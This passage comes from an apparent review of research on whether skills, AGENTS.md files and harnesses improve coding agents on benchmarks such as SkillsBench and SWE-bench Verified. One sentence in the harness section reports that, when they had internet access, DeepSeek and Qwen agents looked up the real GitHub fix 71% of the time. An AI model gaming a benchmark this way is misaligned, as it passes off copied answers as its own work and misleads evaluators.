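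SkillsBench instructions omit more detail. In one task, agents use streamflow data to identify the stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised their statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that names the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for flood frequencies, they passed 68.5% of the time. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks with the largest gains and found that some of the skills specified the exact file format or a property of the result that the tests check. The leakage rules allow this because such details apply to many tasks, but part of the gain still comes from telling a competent agent what the tests require.

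The maintainers also selected tasks on which skills made a difference. Contributors had to confirm that the skills made their task significantly easier, and reviewers ran agents with and without the skills and rejected tasks with no measurable difference as "low-signal". This resembles a drug trial that enrols only patients who have already responded to the drug. The skills were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 out of 12 on a quality scale where public skills average 6.2. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario.

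Selection and task wording probably account for most of the disagreement, although no experiment has separated their effects. An experiment could do so by rewriting the SkillsBench instructions in as much detail as the SWE-Skills-Bench requirements and measuring the gains again. For now, SkillsBench is better evidence of what a well-matched skill can add when a task's instructions are incomplete, and SWE-Skills-Bench is better evidence of what a public skill adds to a fully specified programming task.

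### What a single added rule does

A study of how maintainers revise their skills supports the idea that a skill helps when it contains something the agent hasn't been told. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and last versions of 2,608 skills and picked out added rules that name a command, file path or identifier. For each rule, a model wrote a request that needed the rule but didn't mention it. Other models then answered the request with either the first or last version of the skill in their prompt.

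Across 16 open models, the new version raised the share of answers that followed the rule by an average of 41 percentage points. The gain was 51 to 66 points, depending on the model, when the rule named something the old version had never mentioned, but only 8 points when the old version already mentioned it.

In a control experiment with four small models, unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect. Li and colleagues' benchmark had no such control, and they say its agents might have benefited from a longer prompt whatever it contained.

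The agents improved more at following a rule than at solving the task. Wang and colleagues ran four agents on 80 tasks in a sandbox. The agents took the action the rule required 23 percentage points more often with the new version. For three of the agents, people who didn't know which version had produced a result also judged whether it was correct. The share judged correct rose by 10 points across the three agents and by 6 points for the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a 95% interval from −6 to +18.

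These tasks all needed the new rule. An annotator labelled a sample of later changes to the same parts of each project to estimate how often ordinary work needs it, and about 25% of the changes did (95% interval 14% to 40%). If the rule has no effect on the rest, the average gain in required actions falls from 23 points to about 6 (0.25 × 23). A skill that looks very useful on tasks chosen to need it can therefore be only slightly useful in daily work. Having the skill's text in the prompt raised token use by 50% on average, and this increase doesn't shrink in daily work as the gain does.

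### When the agent has to find the right skill

In both benchmarks, the skills had already been matched to the tasks. A user may instead have a large library with no skill that exactly fits the task. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* reports tests in which agents searched a collection of 34,000 real skills. The gains from skills shrank steadily as the conditions became more realistic, and in the hardest setting the pass rate was close to that of agents without skills.

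Rewriting the retrieved skills to suit the task recovered much of the loss, provided that the skills were already reasonably relevant and well written. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, retrieval and rewriting together raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.7% to 65.5%, a gain of about seven tasks. This is encouraging because nobody wrote the skills for these tasks or chose the tasks to suit the skills. But rewriting a skill is also extra work on the task, and an agent that spent the same effort on planning without a skill library might have improved too.

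Loading on demand can reduce a skill's benefit even when there is only one skill to find. When Wang and colleagues gave their four agents only the skill's name and description and let them decide whether to open the file, the gain in required actions fell from 23 points to 12. Sonnet 4.5 kept its whole gain of 19 points, while the three open models kept about 38% of theirs. How often the agents opened the file doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen 3.5-27B, one of the open models, opened it about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Qwen's loss also can't be explained by how often it acted on the rule after seeing it (61% of runs, against 88% for Sonnet 4.5), because it did no better (62%) with the whole skill in its prompt. The sandbox cut long files short, and about 30% of these two agents' reads never showed the rule, so agents that see whole files would probably keep more of the gain.

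*SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a fuller test of this, but the published version contains no results. The test would compare no skill, a hand-picked skill and a skill that the agent selects from a library. It would run every model in every harness on research tasks in materials science and biology.

### Instruction files

The harness always loads an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, so the agent doesn't have to find the right text. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether these files help agents resolve GitHub issues. It used 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories had none. Four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, attempted each task once under each condition.

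Files that the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by 2 points on the new tasks (p = 0.37). Files from the developers raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). None of these changes was statistically significant. The developers' files led to a higher success rate than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons and would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

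The agents followed the instructions in the files. They used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the higher cost. But they didn't reach the relevant code sooner, even though many of the files contained an overview of the repository.

As on SWE-Skills-Bench, the agents worked from detailed task descriptions. For the new tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the issues to include a specification and the expected behaviour. They also judged success only by whether the tests passed. A file that gets an agent to follow a team's conventions may be useful even if it never turns a failure into a pass, and they recommend limiting such files to requirements of that sort.

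*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on up to 17 tasks from three repositories, with three runs per condition. The agent had no context file, the whole file in its prompt, or a set of reference pages it could open when needed.

| Condition | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Codex, GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6 | 56.9 |
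| Reference pages on request | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Khatri calculates that the differences are below 10 points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex, but cautions that the experiment does not firmly establish this. With so few tasks, it would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect would require 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri examined runs that failed only one to four tests and found mistakes in design and implementation, such as an optimisation with a subtle bug, that no fact about the repository would have prevented. A useful fact did save time in one repository, whose file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner, though the comparison covered only five tasks.

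### Successive model generations

A newer model may already do what a skill recommends, which would make the skill matter less, but it might also follow the skill better. Li and colleagues point out that Anthropic's training has made Claude models familiar with the skill format.

SkillsBench includes two pairs of successive models, with each pair tested in the same harness. The gain from skills fell from 11.1 points with Opus 4.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4.8, but rose from 16.8 with MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 with M3, although M3 also did much better than M2.7 without skills. Each pass rate has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so both changes could be due to chance.

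Across all 18 configurations, the gain from skills is almost uncorrelated with the score without them (about −0.03), partly because the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, also gained least. Excluding that model, the correlation is about −0.3, so stronger agents tended to gain slightly less. Between the first and latest versions of the benchmark, the average score without skills rose from 24.3% to 33.9%, while the average gain stayed at about 16 points. However, Li and colleagues changed the set of tasks and kept selecting for tasks on which skills help, so the steady gain is weak evidence about skills in general.

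Wang and colleagues made the more careful comparison, testing successive releases within the same model families on the same requests. In 12 comparisons, they found no significant difference between older and newer models in how much an added rule helped. A difference larger than about 8 points, a fifth of the average effect, is unlikely. The result was similar for three releases of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 4.5.

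They measured whether a single answer followed the rule, with reasoning switched off. Many of the rules concerned details of one project that general training would not reveal, so newer models still need to be told them. As models improve, gains should shrink first for advice on general good practice. The vitest-unit-testing skill shows how this could happen. It helped GPT-5.4-mini greatly by getting it to install the project's test tools and run the tests, but the other three configurations nearly always did that anyway and showed no consistent gain.

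The newest models in these comparisons are Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Lyu and colleagues found that subagents helped GPT-6.1 Sol less than GPT-5.6 Sol because the newer model kept working longer on its own. Skills that mainly tell an agent to check its work may also help newer models less, but nobody has yet run either skill benchmark on models of that generation.

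## What changes when a skill helps or harms

A skill can raise an agent's pass rate by giving it a fact or a program it lacked, or by getting it to do something it could already do. The pass rate alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers have read the records of individual runs and changed one feature of a skill at a time.

### Two skills that helped

Viper is a library for reading a program's settings, and the tasks for the viper-configuration skill involve combining settings from several sources in a fixed order of priority. Han and colleagues found that agents with the skill used Viper in all 40 runs, while agents without it used Viper in only 20 of 40 and often wrote their own settings loader instead. These loaders passed the agents' own tests but failed benchmark checks, such as those on which source takes priority. On one task, an agent that wrote its own loader passed 26.7%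 of the checks, while one that used Viper passed 93.3%.

At least some of the models already knew the Viper library, since agents chose it half the time without being told to. With the skill, they chose it reliably. If the whole 17.7-point gain came from the 20 pairs of runs in which the agent switched to Viper, those pairs gained about 35 points on average. The instruction "use the Viper library" might have helped nearly as much as the full skill, but Han and colleagues did not test a shorter version.

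Vitest is a test tool for JavaScript projects, and the agents had to install it before they could run any tests. GPT-5.4-mini in Codex did so on four of the ten tasks without the vitest-unit-testing skill and on all ten with it, and its pass ratio rose by 41.3 points. In one run without the skill, it saw the error message that Vitest was missing and submitted its code untested. The model could evidently install the tools already, so the skill gave it the habit of doing so. The other three configurations already had that habit, installing the tools in nine or ten of their ten runs without the skill.

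### Templates that overrode the task

The github-actions-templates skill contains workflow templates. Workflows are files that specify the automated jobs GitHub runs for a project. One task asked for four reusable workflows in a folder named ci/. Without the skill, Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code put them there and passed all 16 checks. The skill's template for a reusable workflow starts with the path .github/workflows/. With the skill, the agent put its files under that path, changed a reference between files to match, and failed 14 of the 16 checks. The checks looked for the files in ci/, so the failures reflect the wrong location, not the quality of the workflows.

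Haiku 4.5 made the same mistake on two other tasks. The other three configurations had the same template in their context windows, and their average pass ratios changed by 2.2 points or less. One of them was Kimi K2.6 in Claude Code, so the harness alone doesn't explain the mistake.

Han and colleagues think misplaced files are a recurring sign of harm. In 118 pairs of runs, the run with the skill scored at least 50 points lower than the run without it, and in 39 of these pairs its files were missing or in the wrong place. They report that this never happened to the run without the skill, but a run with missing files could hardly have scored high enough to lead by 50 points. A fairer comparison would count missing files among the runs without the skill in the 122 pairs where the skill raised the score by at least 50 points.

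The largest consistent loss came from asyncio-patterns, a skill about running Python tasks concurrently, which lowered the pass ratio from 83.2% to 66.2%. The cause is less certain because Han and colleagues don't work through an example run as they do for the GitHub skill. They mention templates that led agents to move required files, and elsewhere they blame broad, poorly matched guidance.

A skill can also do harm when its advice is sound. In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested public skills on web projects, each made up of 20 tasks in sequence, with two attempts per task. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 had to add a form titled "Create Blog". It gave the submit button the same label, and the test failed because it found the text twice. Without a skill, the agent renamed the button "Submit" and passed. With a skill for the React framework, it followed a convention that buttons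 should name their action and chose "Create Blog Post". That label still contained the title, so the second attempt failed too and the run ended at task 4. The convention probably helps people who use the site, but here it ruled out the easiest fix.

On SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower pass rates with skills. Li and colleagues compared pairs of runs and found skills that prescribed a needlessly heavy method, displaced a better one, or required a solver the agent couldn't debug. The losses are small, though, with the largest being 7.4 percentage points, or four runs out of 54.

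### Changes that the pass rate misses

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, compared the steps agents took with and without a skill. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 49 tasks in an earlier version of SWE-Skills-Bench, once with the skill and once without it. The average pass rate was only 0.3 points higher with the skill, and on 45 tasks it did not change. A program then matched up the two runs of each task and labelled their differences using fixed rules. It found 522 instances of five patterns.

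| Pattern | What the rules look for in the run with the skill | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural scaffolding | A step from the skill that the other run left out | 11 |
| Edge-case prompting | An extra check for a case the skill lists | 186 |
| Redundant exploration | More work that leads to nearly the same code | 42 |
| Surface anchoring | Text copied from the skill that doesn't suit the project | 184 |
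| Concept bleed | Extra files or content that the task didn't ask for | 99 |

Only about 2% of the instances are steps the agent would otherwise have left out. Far more often, the agent added a check, copied something unsuitable or wrote a file nobody asked for. Most of these actions could not have raised the score, because Sonnet 4.5 already passed at least 90% of the tests on 37 of the tasks.

These counts probably overstate what the skills did, because two runs of the same agent with no skill would also differ. Zhou and colleagues had no reruns to measure that difference, and they did not check the labels against human judgements.

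Their results for individual skills are not robust either. With prompt-engineering-patterns, the agent stopped after the skill's last step, "commit and document", and scored 20 points lower. Without the skill, it had gone on to validate its work. Scores rose by 18.2 points with bash-defensive-patterns and 14.3 with gitlab-ci-patterns. In the later version of the benchmark, which used ten tasks per skill and other models, the same three skills changed the pass ratio by +2.9, −1.4 and +0.8 points, respectively. The early results may have been due to chance or specific to Sonnet 4.5.

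### Separating content from length and packaging

Removing a skill takes away its guidance and also shortens the prompt, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so a simple comparison with and without the skill mixes the two effects. Yang and Fan separated them with a third condition, in which the agent received an irrelevant skill of nearly the same length. If P is the share of tasks solved within two attempts, then

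P(skill) − P(none) = [P(irrelevant) − P(none)] + [P(skill) − P(irrelevant)].

The first bracket is the effect of adding a block of text, and the second is the effect of the right skill's content. The experiment covered 31 skills in 117 pairings of skill and project, with three runs of each. The table gives the average effects in percentage points.

| Model | Whole effect | Adding an irrelevant skill | Content of the right skill |
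|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

Yang and Fan conclude that when a skill lowers scores, the cause is its length for Sonnet and Qwen and its misleading content for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. The evidence is stronger for Sonnet and Qwen, whose scores fell by more than chance would explain when they were given an irrelevant skill. The effects of content are small compared with the variation between repeated Sonnet runs without any skill, whose average scores differed by as much as 4.4 points.

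An irrelevant skill, such as instructions for the wrong framework, could mislead an agent as well as take up space. The longest skill had about 22,000 characters, or roughly 5,500 tokens, so the text is unlikely to have simply crowded out the task. In the study of skill revisions by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, unrelated text had no detectable effect on four small models.

The right content clearly helped on some projects. One required a notice that appears when the user pulls down the page. Sonnet 4 created an empty box for the notice, and the visibility test failed because an empty box has no size. The agent failed on both attempts in all three runs without a skill, and the irrelevant skill didn't help. A skill on web components includes advice to give such elements some text and an explicit visibility setting. With that skill, the agent passed the first task and solved 18% of the project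 instead of none. Sonnet 4's training data must have included this advice many times, but the model didn't apply it unprompted.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a different control, which varied the skills' content but kept their purpose the same. GPT-5.5 wrote a useful and a "toxic" version of each skill, and Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that an agent operates through code. The model solved 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the useful versions and 20% with the toxic ones. The sample is small, but merely having a skill is unlikely to explain the 20-point gap between the two versions.

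The way a skill is packaged can also keep its text from reaching the model. Yang and Fan prevented this by putting each SKILL.md into the prompt, and Han and colleagues did so by loading the whole file with a command. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues let agents decide whether to open the file, the gain in required actions fell by about half.

The effect of scripts is harder to separate from that of the rest of a skill. Two of the largest gains on SkillsBench came from skills that included ready-made scripts with tuned default settings. The gains were on llm-prefix-cache-replay and sec-financial-report, a task on hedge funds' regulatory filings. Agents never solved sec-financial-report without skills, but solved it 68.5% of the time with them. Its skill also explains where to find the filings and how to read them. Li and colleagues did not run the tasks with the skills' text alone, so their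 results don't show how much the scripts contributed.

*LH-Bench* (2026) ran the opposite test, removing the SKILL.md file but leaving the tools unchanged for agents that turned designs into working web pages. On a scale from 1 to 5, Codex's score for checking its own builds was 1.00 without the file and 2.67 with it. Claude Code's overall score was only 0.15 higher with the file, and Gemini CLI's was 0.05 higher. The test had only seven pairs of runs, but Codex's gain looks like another case of a skill prompting an agent to do something it could already do.

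### Skills that models write for themselves

If the guidance in a skill is already in a model's weights, the model might be able to write it down and benefit from reading it. Li and colleagues tested this using two sessions. In the first, the model read the task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. In the second, the model attempted the task with only those skills installed.

| Configuration | No skills (%) | Self-written skills (%) | Curated skills (%) |
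|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Skills that the models wrote themselves made almost no difference on average in the first version of the benchmark (−1.3 points), but in the later version they lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points. The models may lack knowledge that curated skills contain, but that alone doesn't explain a fall of this size, because a model with nothing useful to write should have scored about the same as with no skills.

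Li and colleagues looked for explanations in a small set of runs with extreme results. In 10 of the 12 runs they examined from Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the self-written skills, which explains why the skills didn't help but not why the agents did worse. Missing runs could account for 1 to 3 points of the drop. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared one trial, and writing skills sometimes used up effort meant for the task. In one case, the first session produced a correct file while preparing a skill for converting a 3D model. It saved the file in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, so the second session had nothing to submit.

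Some self-written skills also contained mistakes. One, for a task on a 3D scan, treated the coordinates as millimetres and its script converted them, so the agent submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill contains a warning against this assumption. Ten days after these runs, however, the maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well. The curated skill had therefore supplied information about which of two reasonable readings the test would accept, which no model could reliably work out from its training.

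The experiment would have given stronger evidence if the self-written skills had matched the curated ones without copying details from the test environment, because that would have shown that the models already had the relevant knowledge. On one task a self-written skill did beat the curated one, but it listed the page elements that the test would check. A simpler test would be to ask the model directly. For example, the flood-risk skill names a standard statistical distribution, so a tester could ask the model, with no skill installed, which distribution the US Geological Survey uses. A correct answer would suggest that the skill prompted the model to use something it already knew.

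### Skills learned from past runs

Models do better when they write skills after attempting similar tasks. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt half the tasks in a benchmark. A model then read the records of those attempts, including which had succeeded, and condensed them into a skill. The same agent used that skill on the other half of the tasks. Across five fields, the skills helped in 75% of the pairings of an agent with a skill-writing model.

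On SWE-bench Verified, all five models that wrote skills from their own runs scored 2.0 to 4.7 points higher with them, solving about 5 to 12 more of the 250 test tasks. Results were less consistent on other benchmarks, and in a simulated household two of the five models did worse with their own skills. Writing good skills seems to be a different ability from doing the task. GPT-5.4 had the best unassisted score on spreadsheet tasks, but its skills helped agents, including itself, less than any other model's did. The much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most helpful skills.

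So a model can write a skill that helps it, despite what the SkillsBench result might suggest. But these skills don't show that the knowledge was already in the weights, because the records add information about what worked. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified also come from only 12 projects, so a skill learned on half of the tasks can contain facts about the code in the other half. It could also contain general habits, such as running the tests, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

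*Learning Globally Reusable Skills for Coding Agents* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that made more use of feedback. After an agent failed, another model proposed a change to its skills, and the system kept the change only if the agent then succeeded on the same case. The system also merged similar changes and tested the result on other past cases. The researchers evaluated the skills on writing tests that expose 108 real bugs in Java projects, and on sorting 500 bug reports from industry, of which 368 were false alarms. In both OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent, agents with the learned skills did better than agents with no added skills or with skills written by human experts. Replaying failed cases gave the model writing the skills evidence that the first session in SkillsBench did not have.

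The information in a skill can also come from other people's code. In *Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026), a collection of skills drawn from code repositories was more useful than collections drawn from agents' past runs when the model and agent loop were the same.

One learned skill can mix several kinds of help. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes a skill that an agent wrote for a cruise-control simulation. It contains a standard controller formula, tuning advice, and the file format the test requires. A different agent, Hermes, improved from 20% to 60% with this skill. The formula is in textbooks and very likely in the model's weights, while the file format is specific to the task.

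### Four kinds of effect

The table sorts the main results by the most likely explanation. Several skills belong in more than one row.

| Effect | Evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Rules that name something an old skill never mentioned raised compliance by 51 to 66 points, against 8 when it already did (Wang, Zhao and colleagues). The curated 3D-scan skill settled which units the test expected (Li and colleagues). | Strong for project details. Weak for published methods, which the model may already know. |
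| New code or access | With a skill that includes a script, the pass rate on llm-prefix-cache-replay rose from 1.9% to 94.4% (Li and colleagues). A missing credential blocked every call to GitHub (Alier Forment and colleagues). | Conclusive for access. The script's share of the gain is unknown. |
| Prompted habit | GPT-5.4-mini installed its test tools on 10 of 10 tasks instead of 4, and agents used Viper in 40 of 40 runs instead of 20 (Han and colleagues). | Strong for the test tools. The Viper skill may also have supplied information about the library. |
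| Interference | A template's file path took one task from 100% to 12.5%, and asyncio-patterns lost 17.0 points overall (Han and colleagues). An irrelevant skill cost Sonnet 4 and Qwen over 3 points (Yang and Fan). | Strong that some skills do harm. The cause is clear for the file path but not for asyncio-patterns. |

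## Whether changing the software around the model changes its score

A skill adds a few pages of text to an agent, but a new harness replaces all the software around the model. If software can change how much a model gets done, changing the harness should have the largest effect. Some published comparisons report large effects. In one, six harnesses differed by 23.8 percentage points on the same set of models, and in another, five harnesses differed by 27.4 points on a single model.

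### What inflates the largest gaps

Liu and Han (2026) cite both figures in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and give two reasons to distrust them. Most such comparisons run each model only once in each harness, although ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified have differed by as much as 6 points. Some harnesses also connect much better to the benchmark than others.

The 27.4-point gap comes from an earlier version of *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tests general-purpose harnesses such as OpenClaw on GitHub issues. These harnesses weren't built to submit patches to a benchmark, so each needs an adapter, a piece of code that starts the harness on a task and collects its edits. One harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. The current version, which averages three runs, gives 19.3% and 71.2%.

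With the minimal adapter, the grading software could not apply 69.1% of the patches to the project's code. Of the 30.9% it could apply, about 62% solved the task (19.3/30.9). The agent was therefore probably doing most of the coding work with either adapter, but with the minimal one, much of that work could not be tested.

Both benchmarks now report smaller gaps for most models. In the current *Claw-SWE-Bench*, GLM 5.1 scores between 62.9% and 73.1% across seven harnesses. The 23.8-point gap comes from *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which now compares seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks and gives partial credit. For nine of its ten models, the best and worst harnesses are 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scores 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness.

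*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-5 scores 33.9% on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with the Mini-SWE-Agent harness and 49.6% with Codex. Leaderboard entries can differ in other settings too, so the harness may not account for the whole gap.

### The rerun as a yardstick

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the shell-only mini-SWE-agent), then repeated many of the runs unchanged to find out how much of a gap in scores is chance. The tasks, all from SWE-bench Verified, were the 45 that human annotators expected to take over an hour and 447 easier ones. The agents had no internet access because, in early trials with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models had looked up the real fix on GitHub 71% of the time.

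The table gives the number of hard tasks solved in each run.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

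Each of the three harnesses has the best average with two of the models, and two harnesses tie with the seventh. Averaged over all seven models, no two harnesses differ by more than 1.5 points, a gap well within what chance could produce. The reruns matter because a lead in one round can disappear in the next. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode in the first round, but all three harnesses solved 24 in the second.

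Four of the models also attempted the easier tasks, where there are enough results to rule out large differences. The next table gives the percentage-point difference in pass rate between each pair of harnesses.

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
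| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

For eight of these twelve differences, the 90% interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points on average, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2, although Claude Code sends the model about twenty times as much standing text. Even on this many tasks, the result of a single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 0.2 points in the first run and by 3.4 in the second. The second lead was statistically significant on its own, but the 1.8-point lead over both runs was not.

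Liu and Han also measured the share of tasks that switched between pass and fail across two runs. On the hard tasks, the median share was 13% for a rerun, 13% for a change of harness, and 26% for a change of model.

These figures are easy to overread. If an agent solves a task with probability p in one harness and q in another, the outcome differs between the two with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

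When p is 0.5, this equals 0.5 whatever q is, so a new harness that raised the chance of solving such a task from 50% to 100% would change its outcome no more often than a rerun would. The matching 13% figures therefore can't rule out that a harness makes an agent more reliable. The evidence against a large gain in reliability comes from the pass rates. If one of these harnesses gave the model an ability it lacked in the others, one would expect many tasks to go from never solved to always solved. Those tasks would all change outcome with the harness and never in a rerun, so the matching figures make this pattern unlikely.

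Two further checks support this. On the hard tasks with the two Qwen models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which two harnesses got different results on a task in both the first and the second run. The same harness did better both times in only 5 cases, about what chance would produce. Changing the harness also affected which files the agents edited little more than a rerun did. The share of edited files in common was 0.79 after a change of harness, 0.80 after a rerun and 0.74 after a change of model.

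### Pairings in which the harness does matter

The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the easier tasks. OpenCode limited each response to about 32,000 tokens, and this model sometimes reached the limit while still reasoning. Claude Code's limit cut off responses in 52 trials, but Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, and only one of those trials ended at the cut-off. OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue, and 34 of its trials ended with a cut-off response. Of those, 33 failed, usually without any edits.

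The limit probably explains part of the deficit. Without the tasks on which either agent hit a limit or lost its trial to a fault, the deficit falls to between 3 and 5 points. When Liu and Han raised the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, OpenCode's successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 trials (p = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's prompt to OpenCode made no detectable difference.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was the best harness on the hard tasks, 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two runs. Luck may have exaggerated that lead, since it is the largest of 21 such differences and was under 2 points on the easier tasks. But OpenCode's standing varied between models more than chance would readily explain. A developer who tested OpenCode with only one of these two models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

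### Comparisons on other tasks

SWE-bench Verified is public, so models may have seen its solutions in training. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) avoided this problem by using contest problems published after the models' training ended and tasks from four private codebases. Each model attempted 80 tasks twice in its developer's own harness and twice in deepagents, a harness that works with any company's models. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. Neither difference is significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include true differences of 7 to 10 points.

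The Opus average hides two larger differences in opposite directions. Anthropic's harness did 9.0 points worse on the 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest problems:

(61/80 × −9.0) + (19/80 × 23.7) ≈ −1.2.

Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results and treats it as a pattern to test in a new experiment. If the pattern holds, a harness may suit one kind of work and not another even with the same model, and an average over a mixed set of tasks would not show this. The pattern did not appear with GPT-5.5, which solved every contest problem in both harnesses.

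*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. One of the harnesses, Pi, is a small open-source agent with tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six differences between harnesses is significant, and it is 1.7 points. Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two harnesses. Dan and colleagues also found that the task accounted for 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3%, and the fit between model and harness for 0.4%. Nearly all the rest was variation between runs of the same task. The pass rates are so high that no harness could score much higher than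 the others, but the comparison covers enough tasks to show that Inkling's poor result in Pi is not just noise.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, all three scored between 48% and 50%. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose scored 38% and the other two 46%. Each agent had one attempt per task, so even the 8-point gap could be due to chance. The harnesses differed more clearly in how their agents failed. With both models, agents in OpenHands often submitted wrong solutions, while those in OpenCode more often ran out of time.

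A better harness might help more on longer tasks. In February 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human would need. METR normally uses two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain agent loop. Triframe has one instance of the model give advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals, then carries out the one rated highest.

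METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared each with the METR harness that seemed to suit the model better, which was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. To estimate the uncertainty, it recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests Triframe may be better, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. METR's versions of the commercial harnesses were somewhat rough, and the agents worked alone, whereas people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively.

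Scores can vary a lot between runs, even on one task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored the program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. Comparing two of the pairings on three runs each would have ranked the weaker one first 28% to 44% of the time.

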